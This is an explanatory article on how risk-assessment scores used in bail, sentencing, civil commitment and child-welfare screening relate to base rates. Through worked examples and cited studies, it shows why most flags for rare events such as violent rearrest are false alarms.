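# How AI risk scores should convey base rates to officials who arrest, detain or remove children

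## What a risk score tells an official, and what a base rate is

A risk score is a number or grade, computed from data about a person, that rates how likely an event is. Judges use risk scores when deciding whether to hold someone before trial and, in some US states, what sentence to give. Child protection workers use them when choosing which families to investigate, and police forces use them to pick out people for attention. All these officials can make coercive decisions, which are official acts imposed on a person against their will, such as a stop, arrest, detention, commitment, investigation or the removal of a child.

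When Judge Scott Horne of La Crosse County, Wisconsin, sentenced Eric Loomis, the presentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by the company Northpointe. Three bars on a scale from one to ten showed a high risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he denied it and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), quoted Horne's reasons for ruling out probation: the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools which "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend." Horne imposed two consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement. He later said that he would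 have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

A judge in that position needs to know how many people like this one will do the thing feared, and by when. The bars do not show this. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that COMPAS gives no specific likelihood for the individual, only a comparison with a similar group. A defense expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

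*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), provides the missing count for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of those COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again within two years. Of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20 percent went on to commit one. Northpointe disputed the analysis, which also dealt with racial disparities. Still, on these figures, a warning about crime in general was about three times as likely to prove correct as a warning about violence, and someone reading the bars could not have known this.

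### Base rate, absolute risk and relative risk

Much of that gap comes from the base rate, which is the share of a defined group to whom an event happens within a defined period. Violent crime has a lower base rate than crime as a whole. Changing the group, event or period changes the base rate. The *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows how it differs between groups assessed with Static-99R, a ten-item scale for men with a charge or conviction for a sexual offense. In samples of ordinary correctional cases, 483 of 7,244 men had a new charge or conviction for a sexual offense within five years, a base rate of about 7 in 100. In samples that officials had already picked out as high in risk or need, it was 164 of 860, or about 19 in 100.

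Absolute risk is the chance of the event for people with a given score. Relative risk is how one person's or group's risk compares with another's, as a ratio, a rank or a label. By the workbook's norms for ordinary cases, a man who scores 6 on Static-99R is at the 94th percentile, has 3.77 times the risk of a man with the median score, and belongs to the level called "well above average risk." He also has a 17.6 percent chance of a new charge or conviction for a sexual offense within five years, so about 82 of 100 such men will have none in that time. All four descriptions are correct, but only the last is an absolute risk. Relative risk is often good enough for allocating treatment places or supervision, as Helmus and colleagues say, because the decision there is who comes first. A judge deciding whether to confine anyone at all needs the absolute risk, because a man can rank high even when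 a new charge or conviction is unlikely.

Score bands and flags let an official take in a risk at a glance. A score band is one of several equal-sized groups, such as tenths or twentieths, into which people are sorted by risk. In one trial of a child-welfare tool, listed in the AEA RCT Registry of economics experiments, a score of 20 meant the highest 5 percent of risk. A flag is a yes-or-no mark that shows whether a score has passed a cutoff.

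### How good a flag is

Several measures describe a flag's performance, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that courts release 1,000 people and 100 of them commit a new offense within the year. A tool flags 240 of the 1,000, including 60 of the 100 who commit a new offense.

| Term | Meaning | In this group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the event whom the tool flags | 60 of 100, or 60% |
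| False positive rate | Share of people without the event who get a flag all the same | 180 of 900, or 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people to whom the event happens | 60 of 240, or 25% |
| False alarm share | Share of flagged people to whom it does not happen | 180 of 240, or 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | Sensitivity divided by false positive rate; how strong the flag is as evidence | 60% ÷ 20%, or 3 |

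The false positive rate and the false alarm share count the same 180 people, but the first divides them by everyone who did not have the event and the second by everyone who was flagged. The gap between the two widens as the event becomes rarer. A vendor can truthfully report a false positive rate of 20 percent to a judge, but a judge deciding about a flagged person needs the false alarm share, which is 75 percent. The 61 and 20 percent from Broward County are positive predictive values, the shares of flagged people who did have the predicted event.

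Calibration is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match the rates later observed. If a well-calibrated tool gives 500 people a 20 percent risk, about 100 of them should have the event. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who has the event above a random person who doesn't. Ranking people at random would give an AUC of 0.5. Static-99R has an AUC of about 0.70, which Helmus and colleagues describe for courts as a 70 percent chance that a random recidivist has a higher score than a random non-recidivist.

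A tool can have a good AUC and still give the wrong percentages. If someone halved every probability, people would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but the tool would no longer be calibrated. In practice, tools lose calibration when they are used in a place where the event is more common or less common than where the tool was developed. Lee and Hanson (2021) started from the hypothesis that base rates would vary from sample to sample while the ranking held steady when they revised the Static-99R tables in *Updated 5-Year and New 10-Year Sexual Recidivism Rate Norms for Static-99R*.

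### What four tools put on the page

| Tool | Reader | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | Judge, before trial | Missed hearing; new arrest; new arrest for violence | While on pretrial release, however long that lasts |
| COMPAS | Judge, at bail or sentencing | New crime; new violent crime | Two years |
| Static-99R | Courts and correctional staff | New charge or conviction for a sexual offense | 5, 10 or 20 years |
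| Child-welfare screening scores | Staff who screen reports of abuse or neglect | Removal of the child from home | Two years |

The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, the judge gets a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a violence flag that is either present or absent. The flag omits much of the information used to set it. Under the points tables in the same organization's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a person can get from 0 to 7 points for violence, and four or more trigger the flag. A 19-year-old arrested for a violent offense while another charge is pending has four points without a single conviction, and gets the same flag as someone with seven.

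Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires a report on a defendant to show the two scaled scores and the flag. Its core requirements do not include a percentage. It recommends expressing the scores as a likelihood of success rather than failure.

A COMPAS score shows which tenth of a comparison group a person falls in. On a sample page from Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, bars for violence, recidivism, failure to appear and non-compliance run from 1 to 10 under the headings "Low," "Medium" and "High." A 10 means the top tenth, but the bars don't show how many people in that tenth reoffend.

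The Static-99R workbook offers several report templates, so what a court sees depends on which one the evaluator chooses. One gives only the risk level. Another states, for every 100 people with the same score, how many will have a new charge or conviction within five years and how many will not. Helmus and colleagues ask evaluators to use one template consistently in each context and not to switch to favor one side.

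The child-welfare tools come closest to printing an answer to the judge's question. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of social workers saw a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a reported family. The screen displayed the household's highest score most prominently. The bottom-left corner showed the chance that the agency would remove the child within two years, which was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15, and 48 percent at 20. Few people would guess from the scale that a child who scores 15 has an 86 percent chance of staying at home over that period, or that slightly more than half of children who score 20 do.

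The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) in Pennsylvania explained that when a family scores 18 to 20 and has a child under 16, the call screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor overrides it. Investigators never see the score. The score predicts whether a judge will order the child removed within two years, but on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department describes it as estimating the likelihood of "harm within two years." These events have different base rates, because some harmed children stay at home and removal depends partly on what officials decide.

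### Base-rate neglect

Printing the base rate helps only if the reader uses it. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by its details and ignore how common the event is. The classic evidence comes from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather dull and unsociable student, and asked which subject he was probably studying. More than 95 percent ranked computer science as more likely than humanities and education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though they had little faith in the kind of personality test behind it.

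Their experiment with engineers and lawyers is a cleaner test, because it stated the base rate outright. Participants read short descriptions of men drawn from a pool of 100 and gave the probability that each was an engineer. The first group heard that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the second that it held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a description equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the description as evidence. Both groups read the same descriptions, so that strength cancels out, and the second group's odds should have been 5.44 times as high as the first's, which is (70/30) ÷ (30/70). If the first group answered 50 percent, the second should have answered about 84 percent, but the average answers were 50 and 55 percent.

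One description, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, so the right answers were 30 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other. The median answer in both groups was 50 percent. When participants had no description, they correctly answered 30 and 70 percent, so the uninformative description made their answers worse.

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had exaggerated the result. Koehler reviewed the literature, including the engineer and lawyer studies, and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them through experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. Koehler also doubted that Bayes' rule is a fair standard for most real decisions, where base rates are ambiguous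 and unstable and the decision maker may have goals besides accuracy. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

Koehler seems right about the word "ignore." The difference between 50 and 55 percent was small but statistically significant, so the participants gave the base rate some weight, but far too little. The conditions Koehler listed also suggest that neglect depends partly on how someone presents the problem.

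### When the reader can lock someone up

A wrong guess about Tom W. harmed nobody, but Broward County uses risk scores like those from COMPAS to set bond. Two cases there illustrate the two kinds of error. Brisha Borden, 18, was arrested after picking up a child's bicycle and scooter. She scored 8, a high risk, but had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, arrested for shoplifting, scored 3, a low risk, but later broke into a warehouse and received an eight-year prison term. Angwin and colleagues chose the pair for contrast, so the two cases don't indicate how often COMPAS errs.

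Underrating a risk harms different people than overrating it. If an official underrates a risk, someone may be hurt, and in child protection a child may die. Overrating a risk harms the person detained or investigated, who usually cannot prove that the feared event would never have happened.

Officials also have little chance to learn from the second kind of error. A judge may hear about it if someone they released is arrested again, but never finds out whether a person they detained for fear of a new crime would have committed one. Experience was one of Koehler's conditions for using base rates well, and a judge who detains most flagged people gets very little experience of how flagged people behave when released.

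## Why most flags for rare events are false alarms

Suppose courts release 1,000 people before trial, and police rearrest 30 of them for a violent offense before their cases end, a base rate of 3 percent. A tool that flags people as high risk for violence has a sensitivity of 40 percent, so it flags 12 of those 30. Its false positive rate is 10 percent, so it also flags 97 of the other 970. Of the 109 people it flags, 97 are not rearrested for a violent offense.

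| | Violent rearrest | No violent rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 97 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 873 | 891 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 109 flagged people are rearrested for a violent offense, so the positive predictive value is 11 percent and the other 89 percent of flags are false alarms. The numbers in this example are rounded but realistic. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the rate of rearrest for a violent felony before trial at 2 to 5 percent in most US jurisdictions. From the Broward County data, Pollanen also calculates a sensitivity and false positive rate for the COMPAS violence flag similar to those used here.

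A flag is informative to a judge, because 12 of the 109 flagged people have a violent rearrest, or 11 percent, compared with 18 of the 891 others, or 2 percent. Flagged people therefore have more than five times the risk of the rest. Most of them are still harmless, at least as far as arrest records show, because people without a violent rearrest outnumber those with one by 32 to 1. The tool wrongly flags a tenth of the 970 people without a violent rearrest, or 97 people, and correctly flags two-fifths of the 30 with one, or 12 people. The false alarms outnumber even the full group of 30, which includes the 18 people the tool missed.

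A vendor can say that this tool flags only 10 percent of harmless people (97 of 970), and a defense lawyer can reply that 89 percent of its flags are false alarms (97 of 109). Only the lawyer's figure depends on how common the event is. Rearrest for any offense has a base rate of 20 to 30 percent, according to Pollanen. If 250 of the 1,000 people were rearrested for any offense, a tool with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would flag 100 of them and 75 of the other 750, so 43 percent of its flags would be false alarms. A validation study of general rearrest can therefore make a tool look much more reliable than it is for predicting violence.

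### How strong a flag would have to be

The arithmetic behind the table is Bayes' rule. The 12 correct flags are 40 percent of 30, and the 97 false alarms are 10 percent of 970. Dividing one by the other gives:

12/97 = (30/970) × (40%/10%)

On the left are the odds that a flagged person has a violent rearrest. On the right, 30/970 is the odds for anyone in the group before the judge sees a flag, and 40%/10% is the likelihood ratio, which is 4. The same division works for any tool and any event. If π is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and LR the likelihood ratio, then:

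PPV/(1 − PPV) = [π/(1 − π)] × LR

A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, whatever the odds were before. Here it raises the odds from about 0.031 to about 0.124, a probability of 11 percent.

The formula can also show how strong a flag must be to reach a wanted level of precision. Call the wanted positive predictive value α, put it in place of PPV and solve for the likelihood ratio:

LR ≥ [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − π)/π]

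For at least half of flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the odds against the event. At a base rate of 3 percent, the odds are 97 to 3, so the ratio must be at least about 32. Pollanen calls this bound the "Likelihood Ratio Wall" and calculates it for a range of base rates. The last column below shows how often a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 is right at each base rate.

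| Base rate | LR needed for 25% precision | LR needed for 50% | LR needed for 75% | Precision with an LR of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 31% |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 | 17% |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 | 11% |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 | 8% |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 4% |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6 at the cutoffs agencies use. On that estimate, none comes close to 50 percent precision for an event with a base rate of 5 percent or less. Pollanen chose 50 percent by analogy with the legal idea of "more likely than not" and doesn't claim that detention law requires it.

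The bound is certain because it is Bayes' rule rearranged. The estimate of 2 to 6 for the likelihood ratio has weaker support. Pollanen measured one likelihood ratio directly, 4.3 for COMPAS (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). The rest is inferred from published AUCs, such as a median of 0.68 for violent reoffending across 19 instruments, and 0.64 to 0.66 for the Public Safety Assessment in a statewide validation.

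At least one tool has a stronger flag, but most of the people it flags are still false alarms. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness*, used Swedish national registers to build OxMIV, a 16-item score for people with schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder. They flagged anyone whose predicted risk of a violent offense within a year was above 5 percent. In regions of Sweden left out of the model's development, the flag had a sensitivity of 62 percent and a false positive rate of 6 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is more than twice the ratio in the 1,000-person example, but the positive predictive value was the same, 11 percent, because violent offenses were rarer. Only 1,050 of the 75,158 patients in the study committed one within the year, a base rate of 1.4 percent. At that rate, a flag would need a likelihood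 ratio of about 70 to be right half the time.

Catching more of the violent people would still leave most flags wrong. If the tool in the example flagged all 30 of them and still flagged 10 percent of everyone else, 30 of its 127 flags would be correct, or 24 percent. To be right half the time while catching the same 12 people, it could wrongly flag only 12 of the other 970, a false positive rate of 1.2 percent. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, a 2026 paper on rare-event prediction in general, likewise concludes that precision collapses unless the model cuts false positives dramatically, even when its accuracy and sensitivity look good.

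### Why AUC hides the problem

Developers usually report AUC, which compares people in pairs, one who has the event and one who doesn't, so it doesn't reflect how rare the event is. A judge may see 32 people who don't have the event for every one who does. Pollanen gives rough figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. Its flags are right about 70 percent of the time if half the group has the event, 25 percent if a tenth does, and 10 percent if 3 in 100 do.

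A tool can have a higher AUC than others but a lower positive predictive value. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 73 samples with 24,847 people in 13 countries. The tools for predicting violence had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median positive predictive value of 41 percent. OxMIV has a much higher AUC, 0.89, but its flags are right about a quarter as often.

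The base rate accounts for most of that difference. In the violence samples of the 2012 review, the median base rate was 32 percent, and follow-ups across the whole review averaged about four years. When everyone rated moderate or high risk was counted as flagged, the tools flagged 92 percent of the people who became violent and 64 percent of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Flagging people at random would have been right about 32 percent of the time, so the tools improved on chance by roughly nine percentage points.

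Sources disagree about whether this makes AUC misleading. Pollanen says it does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to evaluating medical prediction models, says there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC). *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also rejects the common claim that AUC is too optimistic when events are rare, because the meaning of AUC doesn't depend on how common the events are.

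A developer choosing between two models for the same population can reasonably use AUC to see which one ranks people better. But a judge who is given only the AUC can't tell how often a flag comes true. Medical researchers face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early cancer in the esophagus, warns that ranking measures don't by themselves reflect the burden of false positives, and that a low false positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms.

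### Why rescaling the score doesn't help

Suppose the tool in the example prints "40 percent risk" beside every flag, but the records show that only 11 percent of flagged people have a violent rearrest. The developer can recalibrate the tool by adjusting the printed probabilities to match the observed rates. The judge will then read 11 percent, which is an improvement, but the flags will be right only as often as before.

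Pollanen proves this for any rescaling that keeps people in the same order. The same people are above the matching cutoff on the new scale, so the tool still flags the same 109 people, of whom the same 12 have a violent rearrest. Since sensitivity and the false positive rate haven't changed, neither has the likelihood ratio. Some recalibration methods give tied scores to people whom the old scale had separated, but that doesn't make the tool any better at telling people apart.

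If the developer rescales a tool's scores while the agency keeps its cutoff at, say, 20 percent, who gets flagged can change. This moves the cutoff to a different place in the ranking without improving the ranking. A better ranking requires new information or better use of the information the tool already has. Pollanen doubts that criminal records hold enough untapped information to close the gap, and argues that heavier policing of some groups weakens the signal further.

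### What psychologists and lawyers already knew

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen proposed that a psychological test should, at a minimum, lead to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. They found it hard or impossible to tell whether most published tests met this standard, because the reports almost never gave base rates.

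The tool in the 1,000-person example is right less often than someone who predicts that nobody will have a violent rearrest. If a flag counts as a prediction of violence and no flag as a prediction of none, the tool is right about 885 people, 12 it flagged and 873 it didn't. Predicting no violent rearrests would be right about 970 people but would miss all 30 who had one. A count of correct decisions can't settle whether a tool is worth having, because it gives a missed assault the same weight as an unnecessary flag.

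Meehl later presented the argument to lawyers in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment* (Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl, 1968), which asked what could justify confining people for mental illness when they had committed no crime. In its hypothetical example, 1 person in 1,000 will kill, and a test correctly classifies 95 percent of those who will kill and 95 percent of those who won't, far better than any test of the time. Among 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 who will kill and 4,995 of the 99,900 who won't, or about 53 false alarms for each correct flag. Less than 2 percent of its flags would be correct. The test has a likelihood ratio of 19, so half its flags would be correct if the base rate were 5 percent.

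They then supposed that people with paranoia killed at five times the normal rate, though they knew of no data linking paranoia to more crime. The risk would still be only 1 in 200, even though "five times the risk" sounds like a strong reason to confine someone. A state that confined everyone with paranoia would hold 199 people who would never kill for each one who would. Confining only the people with paranoia whom the imaginary test flagged would cut that to about ten harmless people per killer, partly because the base rate in this group is five times as high.

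The same problem later confused the courts. In 1981 John Monahan wrote that psychiatrists and psychologists were accurate in no more than one out of three predictions of violence among institutionalized patients with a violent past. Justice Blackmun relied on this in a Supreme Court dissent, and in 1993 the Court declared such predictions "inaccurate." Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, argued that Blackmun and the Court had misread the evidence. In one of the studies behind Monahan's statement, clinicians predicted that 49 people would be violent, and only 35 percent of them were violent within five years. But the clinicians also predicted that 386 people would not be violent, and they were right about 92 percent of those.

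Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4, roughly the same as for COMPAS. The clinicians' predictions of violence were right one time in three, while the tool's flags in the 1,000-person example were right only one time in nine. The rates differ because 11 percent of the people the clinicians assessed became violent, compared with 3 percent in the example. The bound also applies to a clinician's opinion or a caseworker's hunch, so replacing the tool with human judgment doesn't remove it.

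### Number needed to detain

The number needed to detain is how many flagged people officials must hold to prevent one event. The usual formula is 1/PPV, which in the example gives 109/12, or about 9. With a likelihood ratio of 4, Pollanen puts the number at 6 for a base rate of 5 percent, 13 for 2 percent and 25 for 1 percent.

*Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) calculates how many patients a hospital would have to detain to prevent one from being violent if it used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. The tool correctly flags 73 percent of patients who would be violent (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 37 percent of those who would not. If 10 percent of patients would be violent, the hospital would detain five people for each violent one, compared with ten if it detained people without any selection. Serious violence is rarer. In one large study of patients, 3.6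 percent committed an assault with a weapon or caused serious injury within six months. At that rate, the hospital would have to detain 15 people to prevent one from being seriously violent, and 13 if the tool's sensitivity rose by a fifth.

A fair assessment of the tools should compare them with random selection. In the 1,000-person example, a court that detained people at random would hold 33 for each one who would have had a violent rearrest, while a court using the tool would hold 9. Even so, doing better than random selection may not be enough to justify detention.

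All these numbers assume that detention prevents every event among the people held, which is rarely true. A court may hold someone for two months of a period in which they could have offended at any time. Violence also happens inside jails, and some offenses may only be postponed until release. The formula should therefore include the share of events that detention actually prevents, here called e:

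number needed to detain = 1/(PPV × e)

If detention prevents only half the events in the example, the number of people detained to prevent one event rises from 9 to 18. If it prevents a quarter, the number rises to 36. Pollanen states the assumption that detention prevents every event but doesn't correct the published numbers for it, and the correction could be large. Pollanen cites a study of quasi-randomly assigned judges by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which found that releasing marginal defendants, whom some judges would detain and others would release, raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, that means detaining about 200 such defendants to prevent one violent crime. The number could be much lower for people with a violence flag, because the study's estimate applies only to marginal defendants.

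The formula can also err in the other direction. It counts people, not offenses, so a detention that prevents three assaults by the same person counts the same as one that prevents a single assault. It also omits how long each person must be held. Fazel, Singh and colleagues report a median of only 2 for violence tools, but the follow-ups averaged about four years. Preventing all of that violence by detention would have meant holding two people for years for each person who would have offended.

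When an event is rare, almost any method of clearing people will be right nearly all the time, so a tool's accuracy among people it doesn't flag also needs to be compared with the base rate. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues recommend OxMIV as a way to identify patients at low risk. More than 99 percent of the patients it leaves unflagged commit no violent offense within a year, but the figure for all patients in the study is 98.6 percent. In the 1,000-person example, 98 percent of people without a flag have no violent rearrest, compared with 97 percent of the whole group.

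### Whether a false alarm is a mistake

A tool's defenders can object that "false alarm" is the wrong description. If a tool gives each of 109 people an 11 percent risk of violent rearrest and 12 of them are rearrested for violence, its forecast was correct. A weather forecaster who gives an 11 percent chance of rain isn't wrong just because it stays dry. By this reasoning, the error begins only when someone labels an 11 percent risk "high risk" and a judge reads the label as a prediction that the person will be rearrested.

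The objection is right about the forecast, and it is a good reason to print the 11 percent. But the problem remains for the people detained, because a court must either detain someone or not, and all 109 lose their liberty in full. In *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, Meyerson (2009) rejects two attempts to play down the problem of false positives in preventive coercion. Because such measures are based on the probability of harm, some of the people subjected to them will not be dangerous.

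It may even be impossible to say who the harmless people are. Buchanan raises the possibility that violence is partly random for each individual, so that if events could run again, different patients would offend. Most prediction research assumes instead that certain individuals will offend and that better tools could find them. If Buchanan is right, each of the 109 has some chance of violence, rather than 12 being dangerous and 97 harmless, and the most any tool can do is estimate that chance correctly. The number needed to detain would be the same, but there would be a limit to how far better data or software could reduce it.

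False alarms also matter less when they do little harm. Mossman's example is an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9 percent of armed passengers and 10 percent of unarmed ones. If 1 passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, about 99 percent of its alarms are false. It is wrong more often than a detector that never sounds, which would give the correct result for 99.9 percent of passengers. Airports use metal detectors anyway, because a false alarm is a minor inconvenience and a missed weapon could be a disaster.

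That reasoning is much weaker for detention. After an alarm at the airport, a guard can search the passenger and find out in about a minute whether there is a weapon. A judge has no comparable way to check whether someone will commit an assault. A false alarm share of 89 percent might be tolerable if a violence flag were used more like the metal detector, to prompt a closer look or an offer of support.

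### Stricter cutoffs

An agency can also reduce the share of flags that are false alarms by raising the cutoff. Mossman illustrates this with an imaginary tool that has an AUC of 0.83, used on 320 hospital patients of whom 80 will be violent. At one cutoff, it flags 120 patients, and half of them are violent. At a stricter cutoff, it flags 36 patients, and 27 of them (75 percent) are violent, but it misses 53 of the 80 violent patients instead of 20.

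A tool's likelihood ratio therefore depends on its cutoff, and Pollanen's range of 2 to 6 describes tools at the cutoffs now in use. A stricter cutoff could raise some tools' ratios above 6. Suppose that, in the 1,000-person example, a stricter cutoff flagged 3 of the 30 people with a violent rearrest and 10 of the other 970. About 23 percent of the flags would be right, twice the earlier share, but the tool would miss 27 of the 30. Similarly, Pollanen expects that if the Public Safety Assessment's cutoff were strict enough for half its flags to be right at a base rate of 3 percent, it would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence.

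Even a nearly perfect tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the event is rare. Mossman imagines a tool with an AUC of 0.99 that catches 95 percent of violent patients and flags 5 percent of the others. Among the 320 patients, 86 percent of its flags are right. Among the 1,000 released people, where the base rate is 3 percent, only about 37 percent would be right.

The 3 percent base rate may be too low, because researchers measure violent rearrest only among people whom judges released, and judges presumably try to detain the most dangerous. If all defendants had gone free, the rate could be higher. A higher base rate makes any level of precision easier to reach, so this makes the analysis less conservative, not "more conservative" as Pollanen describes it. Pollanen's check on the size of the effect is more persuasive. Doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 percent halves the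 likelihood ratio needed for 50 percent precision, from 32 to about 16, which is still well above 6. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the base rate would have to be 20 percent for half the flags to be right.

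## Where the base rate comes from and when it is wrong

The 3 percent base rate in the 1,000-person example measures how often one kind of event occurs in one group of people over one period. Researchers choose the event, the group and the period, and their choices can change the rate severalfold.

### The event and the period

DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, followed 20,209 people released before trial in Fulton County, Georgia. Police arrested 24.5 percent of them again before their cases ended, but only 7.4 percent for a violent offense. At a base rate of 7.4 percent, a flag for violent rearrest with a likelihood ratio of 4 would be right 24 percent of the time.

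The base rate also depends on which charges count as violent. Fulton County officials wrote their own list of violent charges, which is slightly shorter than a standard list of 49 offenses, and fewer arrests count as violent under it. Pollanen counts only violent felonies, which may help explain why the 2 to 5 percent range is lower than Fulton County's rate.

Arrests are only a proxy for what people did, because police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders. Counting a later stage of the criminal process gives a lower base rate. *The Criminal Justice Base Rate Project* (Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues, 2024) puts US arrests in 2000 at 6.15 percent of the population, criminal charges at 2.20 percent (with data from fewer states) and prison admissions at 0.28 percent. When a score predicts foster placement, as Allegheny County's does, the base rate would rise if the agency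 became quicker to remove children, even if no child were in more danger.

The UK Ministry of Justice has figures for much rarer events. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, report that 27.3 percent of adult offenders in one cohort were convicted again within a year, and 5.7 percent for violence. They also studied serious violence, meaning offenses that cause death or serious harm, among 274,811 people with a conviction and a completed risk assessment. Over nine years, 4.2 percent were convicted of such an offense, an average of less than half a percent a year. They chose nine years to make the share as large as possible.

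Even with that long window, most flags were wrong. Among people in the test data whom the best models flagged at a cutoff matching the ministry's current tool, 18 percent of the men and 4.5 percent of the women had a conviction for serious violence. The women's figure is uncertain because the test data included few women, and it was 8.9 percent in the data used to build the model. The ministry described the work as research and doesn't use these models on anyone.

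The periods that base rates cover vary as much as the events they count. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the developers of an Ohio tool started from a base rate of 38 percent for a new arrest within one year, the developers of a federal prison tool from 47 percent within three years, and the developers of a Washington State tool from 25 percent for a new charge within two years. Nobody could tell from those numbers which group was the most dangerous. The pretrial period has no fixed length, so people in a county with slow courts have more time to be arrested, and the county will tend to have a higher base rate.

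### The people and the place

In Fulton County, police arrested 8.0 percent of released men and 5.7 percent of released women for a violent offense. The rates also differ between counties that use or have tested the same tool. The table adds two counties in Washington State, summarized in *PSA Research* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research), and McLean County, Illinois, studied in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020).

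| County | Any new arrest before trial | New violent arrest before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce, Washington | 29.3% | 8.3% |
| Fulton, Georgia | 24.5% | 7.4% |
| Thurston, Washington | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| McLean, Illinois | 15.5% | 5.5% |

Some of this variation comes from record keeping. Greiner and colleagues could not get statewide arrest data, so someone released in McLean County and arrested elsewhere in Illinois could be counted as having no new arrest.

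These violence rates are mostly above 3 percent, so flags should be correct more often than in the 1,000-person example. But in Harris County, Texas, where researchers checked more than 60,000 cases, police arrested only 10.2 percent of people with the violence flag for a new violent offense, compared with 3.6 percent of people without it. The 10.2 percent is a measured positive predictive value, and it is close to the 11 percent in the example.

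### People whose outcomes nobody saw

Like the 3 percent in the example, all these rates describe only people whom judges released. The data can't show what detained people would have done if released, which is what a tool is meant to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this problem as "selective labels."

Developers have to do something about the missing outcomes, and what they do affects the scores. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained models to predict missed court dates from 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. They tried five ways of handling people who had been detained:

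- assume that all of them would have come to court
- assume that none of them would have
- leave them out
- leave them out, but give extra weight to released people who looked likely to be detained
- give them the outcomes of the most similar released people

Each of the five approaches depends on an assumption that nobody can check. Their predictions varied considerably, sometimes more than predictions from different types of model did. Testing on released people couldn't show which approach was right, because all five scored about equally badly, between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

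Fulton County's measured base rate of 7.4 percent covers only the 20,209 people who were released. The study counted another 13,695 as detained until their cases ended. The base rate for everyone would be 4.4 percent if none of the detained people would have had a violent arrest after release, and 45 percent if all of them would have. A more plausible estimate assumes that detained people would have been arrested at the same rate as released people with the same violence score. That gives 9.2 percent for the detained group and 8.1 percent overall, slightly above the measured rate. This estimate could still be too low if judges knew things about the people they detained that the score leaves out.

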